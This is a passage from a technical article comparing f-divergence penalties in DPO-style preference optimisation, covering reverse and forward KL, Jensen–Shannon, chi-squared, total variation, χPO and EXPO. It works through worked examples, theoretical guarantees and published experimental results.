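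Numerical precision also matters more than in DPO. TRL trains by default in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 256 and 512 are spaced 2 apart. Storing a response's total log-probability of around −300 in this format could introduce a rounding error as large as 1. An error of 1 in ℓ changes the margin by β in DPO, but multiplies or divides the response's term by e in forward KL. The sums and the subtraction should therefore use 32-bit numbers.

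An obvious remedy for overflow is to stop ℓ from going below some limit ℓ₀. This makes f' constant below that limit, so the boundary slope becomes finite and the loss no longer corresponds to a DPO-inducing penalty. It also removes the gradient from exactly those preferred responses that have lost the most probability. A better option is to continue f' below ℓ₀ as a straight line in ℓ with the same slope. For forward KL, this means using

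−exp(−ℓ₀) + exp(−ℓ₀)(ℓ − ℓ₀) for ℓ < ℓ₀.

The new f' is still continuous and strictly increasing and tends to minus infinity, so all the earlier guarantees hold. The gradient weight stops growing at exp(−ℓ₀), which is about 20 if ℓ₀ = −3. The penalty now has the shape of forward KL above the limit and reverse KL below it.

When 1.10.0 was the latest stable release, the documentation for TRL's development version listed four values for the divergence setting: `reverse_kl` (the default), `forward_kl`, `js_divergence` and `alpha_divergence`. The last had a separate α setting, which defaulted to 0.5. The documentation gave no permitted range for α, so users had to know that the guarantee doesn't hold for negative values.

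TRL accepts divergences other than reverse KL only with certain losses. Most of these, including the standard logistic loss, a hinge loss and IPO's squared loss, use the difference between the two implicit rewards. TRL rejects other divergences with losses such as BCO, which trains a classifier on each response's reward separately. This matches the theory, because the unknown λ cancels only when one reward is subtracted from the other. The documentation defines the logged rewards by the reverse KL formula, β times the log-ratio, so users of another divergence should check what their logs show before comparing reward margins between runs. The share of correctly ranked pairs is comparable in any case, since every f' here increases with u.

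### Wang and colleagues' experiments

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested the losses on models that are small by today's standards. They first trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same model directly on the classifier's scores with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At the same divergence from the reference, f-DPO obtained more reward than PPO. Reverse KL produced the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with Jensen–Shannon in between.

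Wang and colleagues found that PPO became unstable when they subtracted the forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from the reward of each sampled response. They attributed this to the much wider range of these penalties compared with reverse KL. If a sampled response's log-probability is 5 higher under the policy than under the reference, the reverse KL penalty is 5. With their ratio t = π_ref/π, the other two penalties grow fastest in the opposite direction. When the log-probability is 5 lower, the Jensen–Shannon penalty is about 98 and the forward KL penalty about 742. Treating the penalty as a separate term in the loss, instead of subtracting it from the reward, helped.

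Their main comparison used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's HH data set of human preferences between chatbot responses. They measured accuracy on preference pairs and the diversity of 25 sampled responses per prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much the sampled responses overlap, so lower values mean more diversity. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique, so higher values mean more diversity.

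| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha, α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Alpha, α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

All six accuracies match whole numbers of pairs out of 256 to the precision given, so the evaluation probably used 256 pairs. In that case, reverse KL ranked 172 pairs correctly and Jensen–Shannon 171. Each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is enough to explain this one-pair difference and the uneven order of the alpha results, but not the 33-pair gap between reverse and forward KL. Forward KL would be only slightly more than one standard error above random guessing.

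Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence trades accuracy against diversity. Another possible explanation is that training with forward KL changed the model less. A model that is still close to the reference would also have low accuracy and high entropy, and the forward KL gradient nearly vanishes after a small change. The table has only one run per divergence, so it cannot show whether DPO with a larger β would give the same accuracy and diversity.

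Equal β would not have meant equal penalties either, because Wang and colleagues' Jensen–Shannon generator has f''(1) = 1/2, half the value of the others. In the running example at β = 1, their generator gives (0.061, 0.126, 0.813), far from the (0.187, 0.244, 0.569) on the common scale. The close agreement between Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL in the HH results may therefore be weak evidence about how the two divergences compare at equal strength. We would expect such agreement if training lowered both responses' probabilities, because the two losses then almost coincide. Jensen–Shannon's small advantage in diversity is also inconsistent across sampling temperatures, since its self-BLEU is slightly worse than reverse KL's at 0.6 and 1.4.

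The order changed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged answers to open-ended questions. Jensen–Shannon beat both reverse KL and the alpha divergence, and the alpha divergence did slightly better than forward KL. The models were limited, however. One winning Jensen–Shannon answer, about the central dogma of molecular biology, repeated the same sentence about protein synthesis several times.

In a last experiment, Wang and colleagues measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They prove that tuning can raise the expected calibration error by at most 2√(2 KL), averaged over prompts. Since the error cannot exceed 1, this bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below 1/8, which is very small for whole responses. In their runs, calibration error grew during training, but less so with a larger β.

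### Recent comparisons in reinforcement learning

More recent comparisons use the divergences as penalties in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Choice of Divergence* measures Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@k falls when a model loses alternative ways of solving a problem. Training a Llama model without a penalty sharply reduced Pass@k on both the kind of task used in training and other kinds. Reverse KL preserved Pass@k on the training task but gave a lower Pass@k than no penalty on other tasks. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon generalised well across tasks, and within the alpha family, Pass@k was higher for values of α closer to forward KL.

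Huang and colleagues report a less favourable result for Jensen–Shannon. They trained Qwen and Phi models with several variants of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. On problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, accuracy eventually collapsed in every baseline, including those with a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. The collapse is consistent with their bounds, but doesn't by itself show that large reward gaps were the cause.

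Neither result carries over directly to f-DPO. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually applies the penalty to each token, while DPO uses the ratio for the whole response. The KL divergence of a response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't decompose this way, so a token-level Jensen–Shannon penalty differs from the one in the f-DPO loss. Zhang and Ba also point out that the estimator GRPO uses equals reverse KL on average but has the gradient of forward KL, so the label "KL" can be misleading.

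## Pearson chi-squared and total variation: the cases that fail, and how to repair them

Pearson chi-squared and total variation both fail Wang and colleagues' condition at zero. For chi-squared, this causes a problem only when β is too small for the spread of rewards, and adding some KL to the penalty fixes it. Total variation has a second defect that adding KL does not fix.

### Pearson chi-squared

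On the common scale the generator is f(u) = (u − 1)²/2, half of Wang and colleagues' version. Its derivative is u − 1, so the boundary slope is −1, and the optimal ratio is

u(y) = max(0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β).

The ratio rises linearly with the reward, whereas under reverse KL it rises exponentially. If no response's probability falls to zero, λ is the mean reward under the reference policy, 0.7 in the running example.

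| β | λ | Ratios u | Optimal policy | Formula's gap, y₁ to y₂ | Formula's gap, y₂ to y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3, 1.3, 2.3 | (0.15, 0.39, 0.46) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0, 1.2, 3.2 | (0, 0.36, 0.64) | 0.6 | 1 |

At β = 1, the formula β[f'(u) − f'(u')] gives both reward gaps correctly. At β = 0.5, the straight line with λ = 0.7 would give y₁ a ratio of −0.4. Since a ratio can't be negative, the policy gives y₁ zero probability, and λ rises to 0.9 so that the other two probabilities sum to one. The formula then gives a gap of 0.6 between y₁ and y₂, but the true gap is 1. The difference is the zero-probability multiplier, ν(y₁) = λ − r(y₁) + β f'(0) = 0.9 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.4. As a result, the formula predicts that a judge prefers y₂ to y₁ 65% of the time, when the actual rate is 73%.

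Someone could still minimise the loss −log σ(β(u_w − u_l)). At β = 0.5, however, matching every preference would take ratios of (−0.4, 1.6, 3.6), which no policy can have because a ratio can't be negative. The minimiser therefore depends on which pairs the judges compare. It is about (0, 0.394, 0.606) if they compare y₁ with y₂ and y₂ with y₃ equally often, and about (0, 0.374, 0.626) if they compare y₁ with each of the others, and neither policy is the penalised optimum.

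The gradient also becomes very small when a preferred response's probability falls far below its reference value. The weight u f''(u) equals u, so at a log-ratio of −20 it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and training can barely raise the probability again.

### The safe range of β

For chi-squared we can replace the general safe condition from earlier with an exact one. Write r̄ for the mean reward under the reference policy and r_min for the lowest reward. A policy that drops nothing gives the worst response the ratio 1 + (r_min − r̄)/β, which is positive exactly when

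β > r̄ − r_min.

Conversely, when β is above this threshold, setting λ = r̄ gives positive ratios that average to one, so they form the optimal policy. When β is below it, keeping every response would require a negative probability, so the optimal policy assigns zero probability to at least one response. In the running example the threshold is 0.7, whereas the general condition requires β above 2. With the generator (u − 1)², the threshold halves.

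The range is still narrow for a language model. At β = 0.1, the worst string can score no more than 0.1 below the reference average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge would prefer an average response to that string at most 52.5% of the time. Almost any prompt has some string that scores below this limit.

### Total variation

The total variation divergence, ½ Σ |π(y) − π_ref(y)|, is the amount of probability that the policy has moved from some responses to others. The penalty is β per unit of probability moved, wherever it goes, so any probability worth moving should go to the response with the highest reward, y*. Moving probability from y to y* raises the expected reward by r(y*) − r(y) per unit, so it improves the objective when this difference exceeds β.

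The optimal policy thus assigns zero probability to every response whose reward is more than β below that of the best response, and moves the removed probability to the best response. All other responses keep their reference probabilities. If a response's reward is exactly β below the best, any share of its probability can move to the best response, so there are many optima.

| β | Optimal policy in the running example |
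|---|---|
| below 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| between 1 and 2 | (0, 0.3, 0.7) |
| above 2 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the reference policy |

When β = 1.5, the policy stays at (0, 0.3, 0.7) as the reward of y₂ rises from 0.5 to 2. Over that range, the probability that a judge prefers y₂ to y₁ rises from 62% to 88%, so the policy does not determine that probability.

Dropped responses only partly explain why the rewards can't be recovered. When β is above 2, the policy keeps every response and all the multipliers ν are zero, but the rewards still can't be recovered because every ratio is 1, where f has a corner. We can then infer from the policy only that no response's reward is more than β below the best.

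The would-be loss is useless for training. Away from the corner, f' is either −½ or +½, so the margin can only be −β, 0 or β, and the loss takes only three values. Its gradient is zero wherever the gradient exists. Code that followed Wang and colleagues' formula, which sets f'(1) to −½, would start with a margin of zero on every pair and never change the model.

### Boundedness is not the test

Total variation never exceeds 1, which might suggest that a penalty fails because it has a ceiling. An f-divergence has a ceiling when f(0) and the limit of f(u)/u at large u are both finite, and the ceiling is their sum. The DPO condition concerns the slope of f at zero, which is a separate matter. Applying the test in Pipano and colleagues' corollary gives every combination:

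| Divergence | Generator | Ceiling | Boundary slope | DPO-inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | none | −∞ | yes |
| Pearson chi-squared | (u − 1)²/2 | none | −1 | no |
| Jensen–Shannon, doubled | 2u log u − 2(u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 4 log 2 | −∞ | yes |
| Squared Hellinger, scaled | 2(√u − 1)² | 4 | −∞ | yes |
| Triangular discrimination | (u − 1)²/(u + 1) | 2 | −3 | no |
| Total variation | ½ abs(u − 1) | 1 | −½ | no |

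Triangular discrimination, a smooth, bounded relative of chi-squared, is the easiest of these to misjudge. Its derivative is 1 − 4/(1 + u)². At β = 1, its optimum in the running example is about (0.166, 0.236, 0.597), close to the Jensen–Shannon optimum of (0.187, 0.244, 0.569), and the reward-gap identity holds. Below β ≈ 0.52, however, the policy drops y₁. At β = 0.5 the policy is about (0, 0.111, 0.889), and the identity incorrectly gives 0.933 for the reward gap between y₁ and y₂. The squared Hellinger penalty at the same β still gives y₁ a probability of about 8%, and its identity is exact.

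### Adding KL to chi-squared

Chi-squared is worth repairing because it heavily penalizes a policy for putting probability on responses that the reference policy almost never gives, where the learned reward is least reliable. If a policy moves 1% of its probability onto a response with reference probability 10⁻¹⁰, reverse KL rises to about 0.17 and chi-squared to about 500,000.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep this property and restore the boundary slope by adding the two penalties together:

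f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 + u log u, with f'(u) = u + log u.

The logarithm falls to minus infinity at zero, so the mixed generator is DPO-inducing. Their method, χPO, is f-DPO with this derivative, and its loss for one pair is

−log σ(β(u_w + log u_w) − β(u_l + log u_l)).

The only change from DPO is the extra ratio added to each logarithm. The analysed version of the loss also clips the margin to between −2R and 2R, where rewards range from 0 to R. The clipping does not exclude the penalised optimum, because its margin never exceeds R in absolute value.

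To find the optimal policy, write s = (r(y) − λ)/β and solve u + log u = s. Taking exponentials of both sides gives u exp(u) = exp(s). The Lambert W function is the inverse of w exp(w), so

π*(y) = π_ref(y) W(exp((r(y) − λ)/β)).

For s ≥ 1, the ratio lies between s/2 and s. For s ≤ 1, it lies between exp(s − e) and exp(s). Good responses therefore gain probability roughly linearly in s, as under chi-squared, while poor responses lose it exponentially, as under reverse KL.

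The same identity limits the ratios. Since they average to 1 under the reference policy, the lowest is at most 1 and the highest at least 1. The values of u + log u can differ by at most R/β between two responses, and u + log u equals 1 at u = 1, so

exp(−R/β) ≤ u(y) ≤ 1 + R/β.

Under reverse KL the upper limit is exp(R/β). With R = 2 and β = 0.1, χPO's optimum can make a response at most 21 times as likely as before, while DPO's can make a sufficiently rare response hundreds of millions of times as likely.

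In the running example at β = 0.5, where pure chi-squared gave y₁ zero probability, the mixed penalty gives ratios of about (0.347, 1.149, 2.409) and the policy (0.173, 0.345, 0.482). Both reward gaps computed from these ratios are 1. The mixed generator has f''(1) = 2, so near the reference the mixed penalty at β = 0.5 is as strong as pure chi-squared at β = 1, which gave (0.15, 0.39, 0.46).

### How much KL is enough

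Any positive weight γ on the KL term works, because the derivative becomes u + γ log u, up to a constant, and still falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove the same guarantee for every γ in (0, 1].

The smaller γ is, the lower the probability of the dropped response must go. At β = 0.5, y₁ has probability 0.17 with γ = 1, about 0.0003 with γ = 0.1, and about 10⁻³⁵ with γ = 0.01. The gap formula is exact in all three cases because γβ log u takes the place of ν. As γ shrinks, the policy approaches the chi-squared optimum (0, 0.36, 0.64), and the log-ratio of y₁ becomes roughly −ν/(γβ). A very small γ is valid in theory, but training would then have to push some log-ratios to extreme values before the loss could match the preferences.

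The gradient weight is u + γ, so it is larger for the response with the higher ratio. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon give more weight to the lower ratio. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and a true gap of 2, χPO (with γ = 1) can produce the whole margin either by raising the preferred response's log-ratio alone by 2.9 or by lowering the rejected response's alone by 19. DPO needs a change of 20 in either case. For responses far below the reference, the u term is negligible and the χPO loss behaves like DPO with γβ in place of β.

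### The guarantee for χPO

The theorem compares the learned policy with any other policy, according to how well the data cover that other policy. The measure is the coverage coefficient

C(π) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y),

averaged over prompts. It equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. In the running example it is 1 for the reference policy and 5 for a policy that always answers y₃.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

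- The data are n preference pairs. Both responses in each pair come independently from the reference policy, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, where R is at least 1.
- The set Π of policies that training can reach contains the optimum of the mixed penalised problem.
- For every policy in Π, the implicit rewards β(u + log u) of two responses to the same prompt never differ by more than some number V, which is at least R.

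Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies the following bound for all comparison policies π_c at once, up to a constant factor:

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R) √(C(π_c) L/n) + β C(π_c) + V² e^(4R) L/(βn),

where J is the expected true reward and L = log(|Π|/δ). The second term is the bias from penalising departures from the reference. The third is the cost of overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward. A suitable β makes both as small as the first term. That β depends on C(π_c), which nobody knows in advance, and a choice made without it leads to a bound proportional to C(π_c) instead of its square root.

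Huang, Zhan and colleagues contrast this bound with those for DPO, which are weaker because they depend on the worst-covered policy in Π even when the comparison policy is well covered.

The proof has three steps. Minimising the loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of a reward, so the learned reward gaps have a small average error ε on pairs from the reference policy. For another policy π, the error can grow to at most about ε√C(π). Finally, the learned policy is optimal for its own implicit reward under the mixed penalty, so the penalty counts against any gain from exploiting errors. With D for the chi-squared divergence, the net gain is at most

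ε√(1 + 2D) − βD ≤ ε + ε²/(2β),

however far the policy has moved. Reverse KL cannot play this role, because it can stay small while D is enormous, as in the example with the rare response. The KL term does no work in this step beyond making the reward identity valid.

The example has one prompt and four responses. A common response has reference probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare responses have reference probability 1/(2n) each, and one of them has reward 1. The other rare response and the fourth response have reward 0. The learner knows all this except which rare response has reward 1. With probability at least 6%, neither rare response appears in the n pairs, and the learner may then choose the wrong one.

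For n = 100 and β = 0.1, DPO then assigns about 60% of the probability to the wrong rare response, and χPO assigns it about 3%. Part of the difference comes from the scale of the penalties. If each method uses its best β, the shortfall relative to always giving the common response is about 0.082 for DPO and 0.022 for χPO.

With only this prompt, DPO's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n if β is chosen well. The full construction adds a second prompt, on which the common response is only slightly better than the alternatives and DPO needs a small β to favour it. No single β works for both prompts, so DPO's shortfall is at least proportional to 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for χPO. The same lower bound applies to DPO with an added imitation loss, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy for overoptimisation.

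The bound describes rates, and its constants are too large to be of much practical use. For R = 2, the factor e^(2R) alone multiplies the required number of preference pairs by about 3,000. Huang, Zhan and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model and note that earlier analyses have the same factor. They also show that without this model, if preferences may be arbitrary, including cyclic ones, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the target policy.

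### The summarisation experiment

Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a data set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. The reference policy was a one-billion-parameter Pythia model already trained on example summaries. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries with those in the data set on 512 prompts. The win rates below are averages over three training runs, with standard errors. The last column gives the function that each χPO run used in place of u + log u.

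| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate | Function in χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% | u^(1/4) + log u |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% | u + log u |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% | u^(1/4) + 0.1 log u |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% | u^(1/4) + 0.1 log u |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% | u^(1/4) + 0.1 log u |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% | u^(1/4) + 0.1 log u |

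At the standard DPO setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO perform about equally well. DPO gets worse with longer training or a smaller β, while χPO mostly maintains its performance, although it too drops below 50% after four epochs at β = 0.05. These results are evidence that χPO is more robust to poor settings, but they don't show that its best performance is higher than DPO's. The χPO policies also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence than DPO policies trained at the same β.

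Only one of the six rows tests the loss in the theorem. The plain ratio made training unstable, so Huang, Zhan and colleagues searched over two exponents and two KL weights, and the other five rows use the fourth root of the ratio. This corresponds to a penalty between reverse KL and chi-squared, for which they expect a similar guarantee with a slower rate. They also capped the exponential at e²⁰ to avoid numerical problems.

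The search included four settings for χPO that DPO lacked, which could explain a small lead but hardly 51% against 15%. A difference in scale cannot explain that result either. The function u^(1/4) + 0.1 log u has slope 0.35 at u = 1, so near the reference these runs had a weaker penalty than DPO at the same β. The extra protection must come from high ratios, where the power of u outgrows the logarithm. Pipano and colleagues later used χPO as a baseline for SquaredPO, a comparison covered in the next section.

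### Adding KL to total variation

Adding γ u log u also gives total variation a slope of −∞ at u = 0. With the resulting generator, ½|u − 1| + γ u log u, every response keeps positive probability, so all the multipliers ν are zero. But the generator's derivative still jumps by 1 at u = 1, so any response whose value of (r − λ)/β falls inside the jump stays exactly at its reference probability.

With β = γ = 1, the optimum in the running example is about (0.335, 0.3, 0.365). The reward gap of 2 between y₁ and y₃ is recoverable because both have moved off the corner. y₂ has not moved, and the policy would be the same for any reward of y₂ between about 0.40 and 1.40, so the formula gives only a range for the gap between y₁ and y₂.

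Training starts at the corner, with every ratio at 1. Even a tiny step that raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's makes the margin jump from 0 to β. After that, the gradient matches DPO's with γβ in place of β, except that the margin includes an extra β. Replacing |u − 1| with a smooth approximation such as √((u − 1)² + c²) − c, for a small positive c, removes the corner and makes the generator DPO-inducing with an invertible derivative. The result is a new divergence that changes very sharply near the reference.

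### Keeping an explicit reward model

The purpose of all these repairs is to recover the reward from the policy. Developers who train a separate reward model do not need to do this, so a policy that assigns zero probability to some responses is not a problem for them in principle.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues analyse one such method, χ²-RLHF. It keeps the two stages of ordinary RLHF, but the second maximises the fitted reward minus

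β Σ π(y)²/(π_ref(y) + η π(y)).

With η = 0, this is the chi-squared penalty, apart from a constant and a factor of two in β. A small positive η keeps the sum below 1/η, so a few extreme ratios cannot dominate an estimate from samples. If η is at most β/(8R), the guarantee has the same form as χPO's but contains R instead of V, because a reward model's range is easy to limit directly. However, it also has one extra term for the limited number of prompts used in the second stage and another for imperfect optimisation.

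A second option leaves the model's weights unchanged and solves for λ for each prompt as it arrives. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) does this for pure chi-squared. With c = λ − β, the optimal ratio is max(0, (r − c)/β), so the policy drops any response whose reward is at or below c. The algorithm draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and sorts them by score. It then looks for the value of c that makes the ratios average to 1.

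Suppose the sample matches the running example's reference probabilities exactly and β = 0.5. If we keep every response, the cut-off is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. This exceeds the reward of y₁, so we drop y₁. The remaining responses give a cut-off of (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4, which lies between the rewards of y₁ and y₂, so the search ends. The ratios are 0, 1.2 and 3.2, as before.

The algorithm then uses rejection sampling to draw from this policy. It draws responses from the reference and accepts each with probability proportional to its ratio, so it never accepts y₁, accepts y₂ 37.5% of the time and always accepts y₃. On average this takes 3.2 draws. In general, the number of draws grows roughly like R/β, compared with exp(R/β) in the worst case for reverse KL. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 10 draws compared with 22,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

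The usual alternative, best-of-N, returns the highest-scoring of N responses, so a larger N gives it more chances to pick one that the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, their method's guarantee does not worsen as N grows. They tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference, while their method raised it by 0.9%, which is within its margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and their method 12.4%, which is no clear difference. They chose the best β for their method but kept N fixed for best-of-N, so the comparison somewhat favours theirs.

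Dropped responses can still cause problems when rewards are explicit. Latham and Moharrami tune the weight on a second group's reward until the policy meets that group's minimum. They point out that the objective for this weight can be linear over some intervals. On those intervals, changing the weight does not affect the second group's expected reward, and their curvature result for reverse KL no longer applies.

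## What the loss recovers from preference data

The f-DPO loss recovers the penalised optimum if a chain of comparisons connects all the responses to a prompt. Real preference data connects very few of them. A typical data set has two responses per prompt and a label for the better one, while the model can produce an astronomical number of others.

### One pair fixes one difference

For a single pair, the loss depends on the policy only through the margin, β[f'(u_w) − f'(u_l)]. Suppose that in the running example judges compare only y₁ and y₂, and prefer y₂ 73.1% of the time. With β = 1, every policy for which f'(u₂) − f'(u₁) = 1 has the lowest possible expected loss, about 0.582. Such a policy can give y₃ almost any probability.

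| Probability of y₃ | Reverse KL: y₁, y₂ | Odds of y₂ to y₁ | Forward KL: y₁, y₂ | Odds of y₂ to y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.380, 0.620 | 1.63 | 0.343, 0.657 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.190, 0.310 | 1.63 | 0.235, 0.265 | 1.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.0038, 0.0062 | 1.63 | 0.0062, 0.0038 | 0.61 |

Under reverse KL, the data at least determine the odds between the two compared responses, but under forward KL these odds also depend on the probability of y₃. In the last row, the policy fits the judges' choices perfectly even though it makes the worse response more likely than the better one.

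Moving probability to y₃ is harmless if y₃ is a good response and very harmful if it is nonsense, but the data contain no information about which it is. In practice, a network cannot set each probability separately, so training settles on one of these policies. Which one depends on the network, the starting point and the optimiser, and not directly on the penalty on unseen responses.

### One label per pair

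When each pair has only one label, the loss does not determine the margin. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that −log σ(m) keeps falling as the margin m grows. A DPO-inducing f has a boundary slope of −∞, so as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the margin grows without bound and the loss approaches its lower limit of zero. This holds for any reference policy, any β and any fixed positive probability of the preferred response.

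For example, if a single judge prefers y₂ to y₁, the loss approaches zero as the policy approaches either (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0.01, 0.99), whatever the reference probabilities are. The steep slope at zero that makes the derivation of f-DPO valid therefore also allows the loss to approach zero regardless of the reference policy.

No policy with positive probabilities reaches the limit, so the loss has no minimiser among such policies, and training would keep lowering the rejected response's probability indefinitely. The objection is consistent with the earlier uniqueness result, which assumed that the true preference probabilities are known from the data. With only a single label, the estimated probability that judges prefer the winner is 100%, which would require an infinite reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model.

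### The remedy in Explicit Preference Optimization

Hu and colleagues abandon the implicit reward and write down a loss with the properties they want. They propose two versions, both called EXPO. The first adds two terms:

log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w)) − κ Σ π_ref(y) log π(y).

The first term, averaged over preference pairs, fits the judges' choices using the policy's own odds, without dividing by the reference probabilities. The second term equals κ times the forward KL divergence, apart from a constant. Developers can estimate it from unlabeled responses sampled from the reference model.

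For the same single label, y₂ over y₁, and κ = 1, the loss now has exactly one minimiser, (0.222, 0.578, 0.2). This policy favours y₂ by a finite amount, and y₃ keeps its reference probability because the second term covers responses that nobody compared.

The second version is a squared loss that pulls the policy's preference for the winner, π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)), towards a weighted average of 1 and the reference policy's preference. With equal weights, the target in the example is 0.6875, so the loss no longer drives the probability of y₁ to zero. This solves the problem of single labels, but the loss still uses only the compared responses, so it leaves the probability of y₃ as unconstrained as f-DPO does.

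EXPO also has a different target policy. With full preference data, the first version approaches a policy proportional to exp(r(y)) as κ falls to zero. This policy is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) in the running example and does not depend on the reference probabilities. This limit would be unusable for a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so a good response would need a reward about 1,150 higher than the nonsense strings to match their combined probability. EXPO therefore relies on κ staying well above zero.

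Another of their objections comes from the same difference in target. They prove that if a prompt where the reference is poor and one where it is already ideal have the same preference probabilities, no f-DPO-type loss can improve the policy on the first and also leave it unchanged on the second. This is because equal preference probabilities produce equal margins, whatever the reference policy. But "ideal" here means proportional to exp(r(y)). The solution to the penalised problem moves away from the reference whenever rewards differ, so f-DPO behaves as its objective requires.

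In tests with three responses and a very small β, DPO and f-DPO with Jensen–Shannon put all the probability on the best response, while EXPO recovered its own target. Hu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH data and on film reviews, where both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO. They did not include other f-divergences in those runs.

### Repeated labels and early stopping

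Several labels per pair remove the infinite margin. If three of four judges prefer y_w, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.10. Label smoothing, which treats a fixed share of labels as wrong, has a similar effect without requiring more labels. If that share is 10%, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.20. But this value is the same for every pair with one label, however strong the true preference, so smoothing prevents the infinite margin without recovering the reward gap. Neither method provides information about unseen responses.

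Early stopping probably keeps most real runs from reaching the degenerate limit. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) trained Zephyr-7B with DPO at several values of β and estimated the KL divergence from 32 sampled responses per test prompt. Larger values of β gave smaller divergences, which would not have happened if training had reached that limit. They suggest that training puts little pressure on the model to move probability to responses very unlike those in the data. This is a plausible claim about how networks generalise, but the loss does not guarantee it.

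Early stopping also weakens the theory behind DPO, whose derivation starts from the optimum over all possible policies. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that once training adds constraints such as early stopping or weight decay, the link between reward and policy no longer holds exactly. A developer who stops early may get a good model, but cannot describe it as the solution of the penalised problem.

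### What coverage and realisability add

Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the missing responses. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* analyses two ways to do this. In both, the learner samples responses, obtains a preference between them, refits a reward model to all the data so far, and computes the optimal policy for that reward.

The first method draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. Its total regret over T rounds grows only like log T. A key step in the proof bounds a policy's shortfall by the square of the reward error, averaged over the policy's own responses. If the policy wrongly favours an unseen response, it soon samples that response and gets corrective feedback, which a fixed data set can't provide.

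The second method avoids computing the bonus. It samples mainly in proportion to π_ref(y)/f''(u(y)), which is large for responses whose probability would change most if the reward estimate changed. For reverse KL, this distribution is the current policy. For forward KL, it is proportional to π_ref(y)u(y)², so at the optimum of the running example it would draw y₃ 86% of the time, compared with 57% under the policy. The method mixes in two other sampling distributions in case the early reward estimates are badly wrong. After T rounds, its shortfall is of order 1/T.

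Both guarantees assume realisability, here meaning the true reward is one of the finitely many reward functions the learner considers. The simulations used ten possible actions and linear rewards. The second method did best, but sampling from the current policy was competitive because that policy is already random enough to explore. The results show the value of coverage, but they do not automatically apply to f-DPO because the algorithms keep an explicit reward and solve for λ.

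Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, separates the two requirements for reverse KL by training on known rewards with a squared loss on the optimality condition. If the data give positive weight to every response and the model can represent the optimal policy π*, the loss is zero only at π*. If the model cannot represent π*, two methods that target it can reach different policies. The squared loss finds the policy whose log-probabilities are closest to those of π* on the sampled data, while maximising reward minus penalty minimises KL(π‖π*).

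For preference data, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, assume approximate realisability, meaning that the best policy the model can represent has nearly the right log-odds on every pair in the data. With enough data and successful optimisation, the learned log-odds are then nearly right on those pairs. To extend the result from pairs to a whole policy, they also require a connected set of comparisons for each prompt. They say that data sets with reasonable coverage meet this condition. A prompt with one pair meets it, but the result then covers only the two responses in that pair.

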